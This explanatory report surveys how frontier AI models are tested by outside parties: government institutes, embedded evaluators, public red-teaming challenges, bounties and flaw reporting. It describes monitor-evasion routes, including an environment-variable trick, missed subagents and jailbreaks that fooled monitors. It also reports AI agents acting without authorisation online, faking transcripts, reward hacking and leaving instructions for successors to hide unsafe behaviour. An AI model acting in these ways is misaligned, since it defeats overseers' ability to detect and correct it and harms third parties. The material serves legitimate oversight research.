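Under voluntary agreements, a government institute and a developer may red-team the safeguards together, and the institute reports weaknesses quickly so that the developer can fix them. The British institute, AISI, worked with its American counterpart on pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published in November 2024, and OpenAI's o1, published that December. AISI has since begun working with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and also red-teams the monitors that AI companies use internally.

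An institute can inform people other than the developer. For example, AISI published its test of GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network two weeks after the model's release. According to TRT Haber, AISI had given the prime minister its findings before publication. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's security, used the result to urge British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. This advice was useful whether or not the test had influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model.

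Government tests can have flaws too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's own caveats. The network had no human defenders, some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI also thought the model could do better with a larger budget or a human steering it. Because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network, the test is strong evidence of a jump in ability, but it is weaker evidence of how a well-staffed company would fare against such an attack.

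Testing dangerous models outside the developer's premises also carries its own risk. In one cyber evaluation, AISI ran a challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 runs an agent had acted without authorisation against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to OpenAI, the instructions had named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. However, AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers to measure its underlying ability. In August 2026, while preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for their riskier work.

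### The international network's best-practice document

Governments have begun to agree on evaluation methods. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain coordinates it, according to the British government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice document around its July 2026 meeting in Seoul.

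NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators who use existing automated tests. It tells them to decide why they are testing before they start, and to define exactly what they want to measure. They should then check that the chosen benchmark measures it, that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. If software does the grading, they should compare a sample of its marks with human judgements.

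It recommends that evaluators comparing models always score answers in the same way, but they need not always use the same prompts. If the aim is to find the most a model can do, evaluators may adjust the prompt, because one that suits one model may badly understate another's ability. They should record each change. This fits SecureBio's practice of accepting OpenAI's suggestions for getting the best performance while keeping control of the method.

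The document covers only a small part of what outsiders do before a release. NAAIMES excludes safeguard testing, red-teaming, tests of agents and measurements of how a model tends to behave. It covers SecureBio's benchmark scores on biology questions, but not SecureBio's discovery about refusals or AISI's supply-chain simulation. The gap matters particularly for biological safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge their effectiveness or compare them across models.

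Some of the network's members have published companion posts on questions that the document leaves open. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, except about details that would help someone misuse a model or would compromise a test. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish what decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step. They can then start with light tests and investigate further only where they see a signal. AISI says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

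## Evaluators working inside the company from training onwards

By the time outsiders test a release candidate, the company's own staff may have used the model for months, with permissions no customer will have. Supporters of embedded evaluation want outside evaluators working inside the company during that period, preferably from the start of training.

### What a finished model cannot show

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives three reasons why testing the final checkpoint is not enough. First, a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could do serious harm inside the company before release, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Third, a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

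The point about procedures seems the strongest, because better tests of the model would not help. Developers use monitors, which are often AI models, to read what their internal agents do and flag anything suspicious. Running the best monitors on everything would be very expensive, so developers often run cheap ones on most activity and save the stronger ones for riskier work. The rules for sorting activity by risk partly determine whether anyone notices a dangerous action, and an evaluator cannot discover those rules by questioning the model.

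*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a GovAI paper, gives the example of OpenAI, which reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. But the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. A small percentage is not very reassuring if the unmonitored traffic includes some of the most dangerous work.

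Some warning signs appear only during training. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. During one such phase for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues warn that signs of scheming can also grow during training and then stop being visible, because the model stops writing out its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. Anthropic has disclosed that an error in its training set-up made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could teach a model to make that reasoning look good.

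Apollo Research wants third parties to carry out "training-run assessments" because an evaluator who has only the final checkpoint would struggle to reconstruct what happened during training. The assessors would examine intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. They could also assess models that the company never intends to sell, which outside tests that depend on a public release would miss.

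None of this proves that outsiders would notice what the staff had missed. The best evidence on that comes from two short exercises in 2026.

### METR inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer's internal systems. METR published the results that May in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which compared several developers and also used interviews with staff and tests of the most advanced internal models.

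The tester found three serious weaknesses. Anthropic monitored only activity that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding product. An agent could remove that label by changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it runs, and would then probably escape monitoring. A bug also made the system miss the work of subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task. Finally, simple jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors, even when the tester had warned the monitors about the attack.

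METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw was not in Claude itself, so someone testing Claude from outside would have had almost no chance of finding it.

In METR's check, the tester examined only some of the monitoring systems, and the published account does not mention any test of whether the monitors' warnings reached a person in time. Finding a way around the monitors also does not show that a model had used it. In its wider comparison of companies, METR reported that they differ in how thoroughly they track the computing power used internally. An agent with unnoticed computing power could keep running without anyone's permission.

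METR and Redwood Research then ran a similar exercise at OpenAI, separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

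At both companies, one or two outsiders found important gaps within about three weeks, even though skilled staff were working on the same systems. This is good evidence that outside review adds something here. But the first outsiders will probably find the easiest flaws, so later visits may add less.

### GovAI's seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues published their paper on 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's pledge, when it was still unclear what "embedded" would mean in practice. They set out seven questions for a developer and its evaluators to settle before work begins.

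| Question | Main options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How should they gather information? | Infrastructure; staff; documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period; a flexible period; continuously | Continuously |
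| When should assessments happen? | When the developer chooses; at regular intervals; after particular events; unannounced | Continuous work, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protections | Agreement on all of these in advance |
| What should the public see? | Nothing; a statement that the review happened; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
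| Where should serious concerns go? | No formal route; a senior safety employee; the board or another oversight body; a government body | The senior employee, then the board, and eventually government |

The three areas of scope cover different ways a company could lose control of its agents. Monitoring should catch bad behaviour. Security controls, such as sandboxes that seal an agent off from other systems, should limit the damage if monitoring fails. Evaluators could tell a capable model to try to escape a real sandbox, then check whether anyone noticed. They could also check whether agents hold passwords or computing power that their tasks don't require. Anthropic has said it puts only some of its internal agents in sandboxes, so evaluators would have to ask what the others can access.

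Evaluating alignment would be harder. Evaluators would look for worrying tendencies in checkpoints throughout training and judge whether today's methods will still work on models built three, six and twelve months later. The second task is closer to forecasting than inspection, and one suggestion is to ask the company's technical staff for their own predictions. Evaluators would need expertise comparable to that of the company's senior researchers.

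Having different sources of information lets evaluators check them against each other. Documents may describe how a safeguard should work, staff may know where it usually breaks, and a live test can show whether it works. The developer should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluator.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay continuously, mainly because internal systems change quickly. A monitor that worked in March may not cover the tools agents use in June. Until a permanent presence is feasible, they would accept repeated visits of flexible length, with extra visits after particular events.

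The quarterly reports should explain what the evaluators examined, what they found, the evidence for it, what remains uncertain, and which recommendations the company has not yet carried out. The company could redact sensitive details, but not findings just because it disliked them, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. Reporting every quarter is a judgement call, since nobody has run embedded assessments for long enough to compare schedules. California's SB 53 uses a similar interval, requiring developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

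### Apollo's claim-based design

An evaluator with unrestricted access to a large company could spend months on unimportant questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims and that evaluators focus on trying to verify or refute them. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended.

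Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
- No model attempted it during internal deployment.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

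Subversion here means interfering with the mechanisms that align and control the model or its successors. The claim about internal deployment seems easy to check against the records. GovAI's lists of what evaluators could inspect include much of the evidence for it.

The evaluator would first need to settle what counts as an attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. The company could argue that hiding something from a user is not an attack on its controls. An evaluator could reply that a developer also relies on honest reports to keep control. If the two sides don't agree on a definition before the search, the company will be tempted to choose the narrower one.

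Next, the evaluator needs a list of everything the models did inside the company, including test runs and the work of subagents. An overall coverage figure would not be enough, because METR's exercise at Anthropic found whole categories of activity that the monitors did not cover. The evaluator could send sample activity through the live system and check whether it reaches a monitor.

The records may also be incomplete or false. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. Agents had also learned to fake the record of the commands they ran, which affected roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed. So the evaluator would want to check a sample of transcripts against other records that the agents could not alter.

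The evaluator could then test the monitors' accuracy by planting known examples of subversion and counting how many they flag. Charnock and colleagues cite METR research in which monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average, and 80% when they could also read the agent's reasoning. Access to the reasoning helps only while the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so an evaluator could not assume that an old catch rate still applied.

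A monitor's warning also has to reach someone who understands it. Automatic filters may discard it first, or a reviewer may dismiss it. The evaluator would therefore follow a sample of warnings to see what happened to each one and how long it took.

Suppose, for illustration, that the monitors cover 99% of activity and flag 80% of the attempts they see, and that reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged attempts. The chance of noticing one attempt is then 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 71%. If a model made five attempts, each with the same independent chance of being noticed, the chance of missing all five would be about 0.2%. The assumption of independence is probably too optimistic, because a model that has found a way around the monitors may well use it every time. Five attempts could then be almost as easy to miss as one.

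A single confirmed attempt would refute the developer's claim. Clean records could never fully prove it, so an honest evaluator could say at most that the company would probably have noticed certain kinds of attempt. This weaker statement is much more useful to an outsider than the developer's claim because it comes with a tested catch rate and a list of the gaps.

This design focuses evaluators on what the developer has claimed, but the worst problem may be one that nobody thought to make a claim about. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to look for such "unknown unknowns" as well, which requires some freedom to explore.

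### Reviewing the developer's written argument

In a lighter version of the same idea, the company gathers the evidence and writes a safety case or risk report, and an outsider checks whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. METR did this for Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, the risk that the company's own models might act against it.

This kind of review needs few people and no access to live systems, and it covers the whole argument for safety. It is well suited to finding weak reasoning and admitted gaps. Charnock and colleagues recount many gaps that Anthropic has admitted in its publications. The company's training monitors reliably detected about 90% of the known cheating methods it tested. But when it let a model keep rewriting its cheats after seeing the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below the threshold for a serious warning. Anthropic considers that test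 unrealistically hostile. It has also said that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring, and that it sometimes changes its filters without checking how many real problems they now miss. A careful reader could ask whether the safety argument still holds given each of these admissions.

The same reader could have found the environment variable at Anthropic only if someone there already knew about it and had written it down. The interviews in the *Frontier Risk Report* have a similar limitation. One Anthropic employee told METR that the company had defended against reward hacks, the tricks by which models earn rewards without doing the task properly, mainly by strengthening training environments. METR could report this statement, but it would need to test the environments to check how well the defence works.

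Evaluators can find out from documents that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises, but they often need direct access to discover that a premise is false. They could sensibly read the argument first, find the few premises it most depends on, and use their scarcer time inside the company to check those.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have set up

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which will include red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Outsiders could already do most of this work from their own offices. The new element is the promise that evaluators will observe models during training and verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged in September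 that many details were unsettled, and critics have questioned how independent a paid business partner can be.

The Straits Times reported at the time that Anthropic was also negotiating with METR, and that METR would use its own funding. Punto Informatico later reported that Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator. Satya Nadella of Microsoft has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations. Elon Musk has signalled general support.

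OpenAI's arrangements are narrower and much more specific. Its November pilot involves Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining its four claims about subversion. They will see training data and results, and can query intermediate checkpoints directly. According to UA.News, OpenAI will restrict this access to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods.

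METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date and can set its own priorities within it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR had proposed something broader. A wider assessment of the monitors depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a research organisation that studies the behaviour of AI systems, describes its six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The review could be unusually valuable for its size because OpenAI relies on such tests for many models, and an error in them would carry over from one model to the next. The two organisations plan to follow it with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, including a study of how test results affect release decisions.

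Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right given OpenAI's description. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent assurance.

The pilot does not provide the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, quoted by Boise State Public Radio, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Apollo's team may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees,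 that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Thezvi also notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap seems more important than the missing Slack access. Amodei's original argument for embedded evaluators was that they could verify whether a company follows its own rules, and an evaluator who studies only the models could miss violations.

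The pilot is still promising as a set of research projects. It covers training, which ordinary pre-release tests do not, and enough of its terms are public for others to criticise them. But it falls short of GovAI's recommendations on continuity, breadth and access to staff.

### Leaks, capture and escalation

Companies worry that an evaluator will take their secrets to a competitor. Someone working on site may overhear a conversation or learn how engineers solve a problem without copying any files. In the summer exercise at OpenAI, METR's and Redwood's researchers had escorts and used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI's new protocols also include cooling-off periods. Certain senior American bank examiners already face a one-year restriction on accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator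 could in some respects pose less risk than an employee, who may be able to go straight to a competitor. Working on site also avoids sending sensitive access credentials over the internet. The risk of leaks therefore seems a better reason for careful rules than for keeping evaluators out.

Some of these rules make the evaluation worse. Charnock and colleagues list as a risk that employees may tell an evaluator informally about concerns they have not raised with management. The company would see this as a leak, but it may be the main reason for the public to want an evaluator inside the company. OpenAI's list of approved contacts restricts these conversations. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

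Three former OpenAI safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report object that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now hesitate to say much to evaluators, even approved ones.

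Capture is harder to prevent with contracts. An evaluator who works beside the same people for a year may come to like them and accept their assumptions. Evaluators also rely on the company to invite them back, and they could lose that access if they write a harsh report. Continuous presence, which GovAI recommends for good reasons, probably increases both pressures. Using several organisations and rotating staff should help. The right to publish the conditions of the work is another safeguard, since readers can then judge how much to trust a favourable finding.

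Evaluators' publication rights have improved somewhat. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report after the summer exercise, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose the redactions. Under the November terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

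Companies also have legal reasons to avoid learning about problems. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company could have to hand over an evaluator's notes in the same way. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A company facing such a suit may hesitate to commission a frank account of its failures. Charnock and colleagues suggest several protections, including an exit clause that would let the developer withdraw before publication. This clause would badly weaken the arrangement, because a company would be most likely to use it when the findings were worst. Requiring the evaluator to announce the withdrawal would reduce the damage.

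An evaluator may do good work without changing what the company does. Apollo Research itself warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in development decisions. OpenAI says it fixed all the vulnerabilities reported by METR and Redwood that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they published their summary. Fixing a monitor also takes fairly little effort, and a finding serious enough to justify stopping a large training run would test the company's commitment much more severely.

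GovAI proposes that a named senior employee be accountable for reviewing the evaluators' findings, and that the company publish which recommendations it accepts and how it plans to carry them out. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, evaluators would take the most serious cases to a government body if the company's own governance had failed to deal with them.

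No step in this sequence gives the evaluator power to halt anything. There is a reasonable argument for that, because a small nonprofit with a veto over a company's research would face enormous pressure, and its mistakes could be very expensive. But the last step then needs a government with the legal power and technical knowledge to act on the evaluator's findings. Illinois's SB 315 goes part of the way by requiring large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules. That auditor is harder to dismiss than an evaluator in a voluntary pilot, which a company can end by declining to renew it.

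## Opening the tests to a wider community

Invited experts, government institutes and embedded evaluators all work in small groups whose members tend to have similar training. A popular model's users are far more varied. Supporters of a broad final round want many of these users to try the product shortly before or after release. They also want the people it may harm to help decide what counts as harm.

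### The case for a late, broad round

Software companies already use crowds to look for security flaws. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* that a company's own team is limited in size and expertise, while a public product may face a huge number of attackers who know different techniques. A large group of outside testers comes closer to matching those attackers.

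A wider group may also notice possible harms missing from the testers' list. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) gives two examples from older fields. For roughly two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. When Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines in 1993, he found that almost all of it came from implementation flaws, deployment mistakes and exploited human procedures. In medicine, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More proofs, or more calibration on the same people, would not have revealed either problem.

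Language is the most obvious gap in tests of AI models. Gaikwad sent harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, to a small open-weight model from Meta in English and five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English. In Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests, or 9.3%. Software translated the requests and labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The experiment took one researcher about two hours on a consumer computer, so a first check is easy once somebody thinks of testing in Yoruba. The main argument for involving a wider community is that it would include people who think of such tests.

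Developers have practical reasons to hold this round late. They can hardly keep an unfinished model secret after showing it to thousands of strangers, and testers learn more when the product has its real interface and filters. By then, staff and invited experts should also have removed the faults that everyone would otherwise report.

### Four ways to involve more people

The word "crowd" covers several arrangements that produce different kinds of information.

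| Form | Who takes part | Usual timing | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public challenge | Anyone who attends or signs up | A few days or weeks, before or after release | Many attempts at tasks that the organisers set |
| Paid bounty | Researchers, by invitation or open entry, who earn money for valid finds | A fixed period, or permanently | Detailed reports of the flaws it pays for |
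| Flaw reporting | Any user or researcher who encounters a problem | Permanently, after release | Problems from real use, including unexpected ones |
| Participatory review | People whom the system may affect, or groups that represent them | Any stage, preferably before the design is settled | Judgements about which outcomes are harmful |

A bounty can be limited to a small group. Anyone can report a flaw, but they need to know where to send the report. Participatory review may not involve attacking the model.

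### The DEF CON challenge of 2023

The best-known public challenge took place in August 2023 at DEF CON in Las Vegas. The White House post *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. Participants tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

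They could choose among 21 tasks, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong or invent a law. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, a set of slides from the organisers, counts 2,244 people, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages over two and a half days. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations as successes and graders accepted 2,702 of them, which is 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which does not match their own counts.)

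ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but very easy to lead into inaccuracies. According to a summary of the organisers' final report, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Someone who spoke with authority about a subject could get a model to agree with a mistake, so a user who is sincerely wrong might get the same result by accident. This seems to be the event's most useful finding, because a specialist looking for jailbreaks may not think about people who mean no harm.

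Coverage was uneven despite the size of the crowd. Participants held 2,350 conversations on the credit card task, about 13% of the total, but only 414, about 2%, on finding harmful behaviour that the model would show in another language but not in English. Participants chose tasks they enjoyed or could do, and a convention in Las Vegas is poorly suited to finding failures in languages such as Tamil.

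Singapore organised a challenge in late 2024 that was better suited to that purpose. According to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), it was a response to red-teaming that remained mostly focused on the West. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that over 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. This was less than a sixth of the attendance in Las Vegas. But people who have not lived near a community may see a stereotype about it as harmless, so the choice of participants probably matters more here than their number.

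In 2024, DEF CON's organisers dropped the search for one-off prompts that worked on several models and focused their second event on the process of reporting flaws in a single model, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024). A winner recounts in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that participants had to find flaws not covered in the model card, a document describing what the model should do. A documented flaw is more useful to a developer than a single bad answer, which may be a fluke.

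### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic has combined a small paid round with a large public one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a safeguard made of classifiers that check both requests and answers. Anthropic first invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, but none of them found one.

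The prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic revised it and tested the new version on 10,000 machine-written attacks. Of these, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against the model without classifiers.

Anthropic then opened the revised system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, challenging participants to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

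The crowd's results can't be fairly compared with those of the invited specialists, because the safeguard, the subject and the number of questions all differed between the two rounds. Anthropic had revised the safeguard to refuse less, which may have made it easier to break. Participants in the public round also had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would not have. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, but says that in a real attack it could update them and investigate suspicious users.

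The episode shows that two months without a universal jailbreak were a poor predictor of how well the revised version would hold up. Anthropic had not yet added the classifiers to its products, so it could still act on what the public found.

In May 2025 Anthropic returned to an invitation-only bounty, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated version of its safety defenses that it had not yet deployed (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Anthropic said it limited entry so that staff could respond promptly to each submission. When the programme ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. It also lists a bounty among the standing protections for its models, alongside internal and external tests of release candidates.

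### Who decides what counts as harm

In a public challenge, participants usually work from a list of harms that the organisers wrote. Participatory review would let them change the list. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue for this approach in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, drawing on 26 interviews and observation of three public events. They object that such events restrict the public to evaluating systems that companies have already built, without giving them a say in the design. They would start from people's everyday experiences of harm and bring those experiences into development early.

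Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. Red-teamers can check whether it recommends dangerous doses. But patients may worry more about no longer being able to reach a nurse, and red-teamers can't find that problem by prompting the chatbot, because it would be working as its designers intended.

Participatory review is difficult because people disagree about harm, and those with time to attend a meeting may not speak for their neighbours. It is also little use for judging whether a model's advice on altering a virus would work. It seems best suited to bias, privacy and public services, where the people affected know things that the developer's staff do not. It is most useful while the developer is still writing its policies.

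### Reporting flaws after release

Users find flaws in released products without any organised effort, but their reports often don't reach anyone who can act on them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations for *FLARE-AI*. Many researchers did not know which channels existed. One of OpenAI's forms had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports.

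Most forms also left out details that developers need, asking only for the name of the model or leaving the rest to an open text box. A user may reach the same Claude model through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product, and a flaw may come from any of them.

A single flaw can affect several companies' models, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. Whoever finds the flaw has to fill in a separate form for each company. If she reports it to only one, the others may remain exposed.

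FLARE-AI is an open-source form that addresses these problems. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which questions appear next. Six fields are required, and reporters can complete up to 30. They can download the report or send it in a standard format to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. FLARE-AI does not store the reports centrally, which reduces the risk of someone stealing a collection of reports on unfixed flaws.

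Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form will probably increase the number of reports, including poor ones, so developers would need enough staff to sort them.

### Legal protection for good-faith testers

Someone who tests a model without an invitation may break the developer's terms of use even if she only wants to help. The developer could close her account or sue her. In the United States she may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. These risks discourage careful people much more than criminals, who don't intend to report anything.

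A safe harbor is a promise not to punish testers who follow published rules. These rules typically require testers to avoid other people's data, do no more damage than necessary to show the flaw, and give the company time to repair it before they publish. Longpre and colleagues consider such protection essential for good-faith researchers. To be useful for AI testing, it should also protect testers' accounts, because testers looking for harmful answers will send the kinds of requests that trigger automated bans, and a ban can end a test long before any legal dispute begins.

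A company's promise to testers does not bind prosecutors, or another firm whose software a tester reaches by accident. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But that was a policy, not a law, and it concerned security flaws, so someone who investigates biased answers or bad medical advice cannot be sure that it covers her.

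Companies cannot authorise people to possess some kinds of evidence. For example, possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even for someone who wants to report that a model produced it. FLARE-AI therefore does not accept these reports and directs users to the appropriate authorities. Longpre and colleagues found that few existing systems give any guidance on this.

Invited bounties avoid much of the legal risk because the company has authorised the work in advance, but they offer nothing to a user who finds a flaw on her own. The main weakness of a voluntary safe harbor is that the developer may decide who acted in good faith, so a critic has reason to want precise rules before she starts testing.

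### Estimating what testers have missed

Every tester eventually has to decide whether to keep looking. Two simple estimates can help, provided that the organisers keep a record of duplicates.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw:

chance that the next report is new ≈ flaws reported exactly once / all reports

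Suppose a bounty has received 200 reports, and 30 of them describe flaws that nobody else reported. The estimated chance that the next report describes a new flaw is 30/200, or 15%. To see why, imagine that any one of the 200 reports had arrived last. It would have been new only if no other report described the same flaw, which is true of 30 of the 200.

The estimate can be high in real bounties. Atefi and colleagues collected 25,358 valid reports of security flaws in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, from both staff and outsiders. Of these, 21,453 were originals and 3,905 were duplicates. Even if every duplicate concerned a different flaw, 17,548 flaws would have had only one report, so the estimate is at least 17,548/25,358, or 69%. This is probably too high for the flaws that were already there, because nobody can rediscover a flaw after Google has repaired it. But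 after 14 years of searching by thousands of people, testers were clearly not running out of flaws to find, partly because the developers kept adding code.

The second estimate, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, returns them to the lake, and later sees how many fish in a second catch have marks. For flaws, the two catches are the findings of two teams:

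estimated total ≈ insiders' flaws × outsiders' flaws / flaws that both found

If insiders find 40 flaws and outsiders find 30, with 12 on both lists, the outsiders found 30% of the insiders' flaws. If they also found 30% of all the flaws, the estimated total is 30 / 0.3 = 100. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain to be found.

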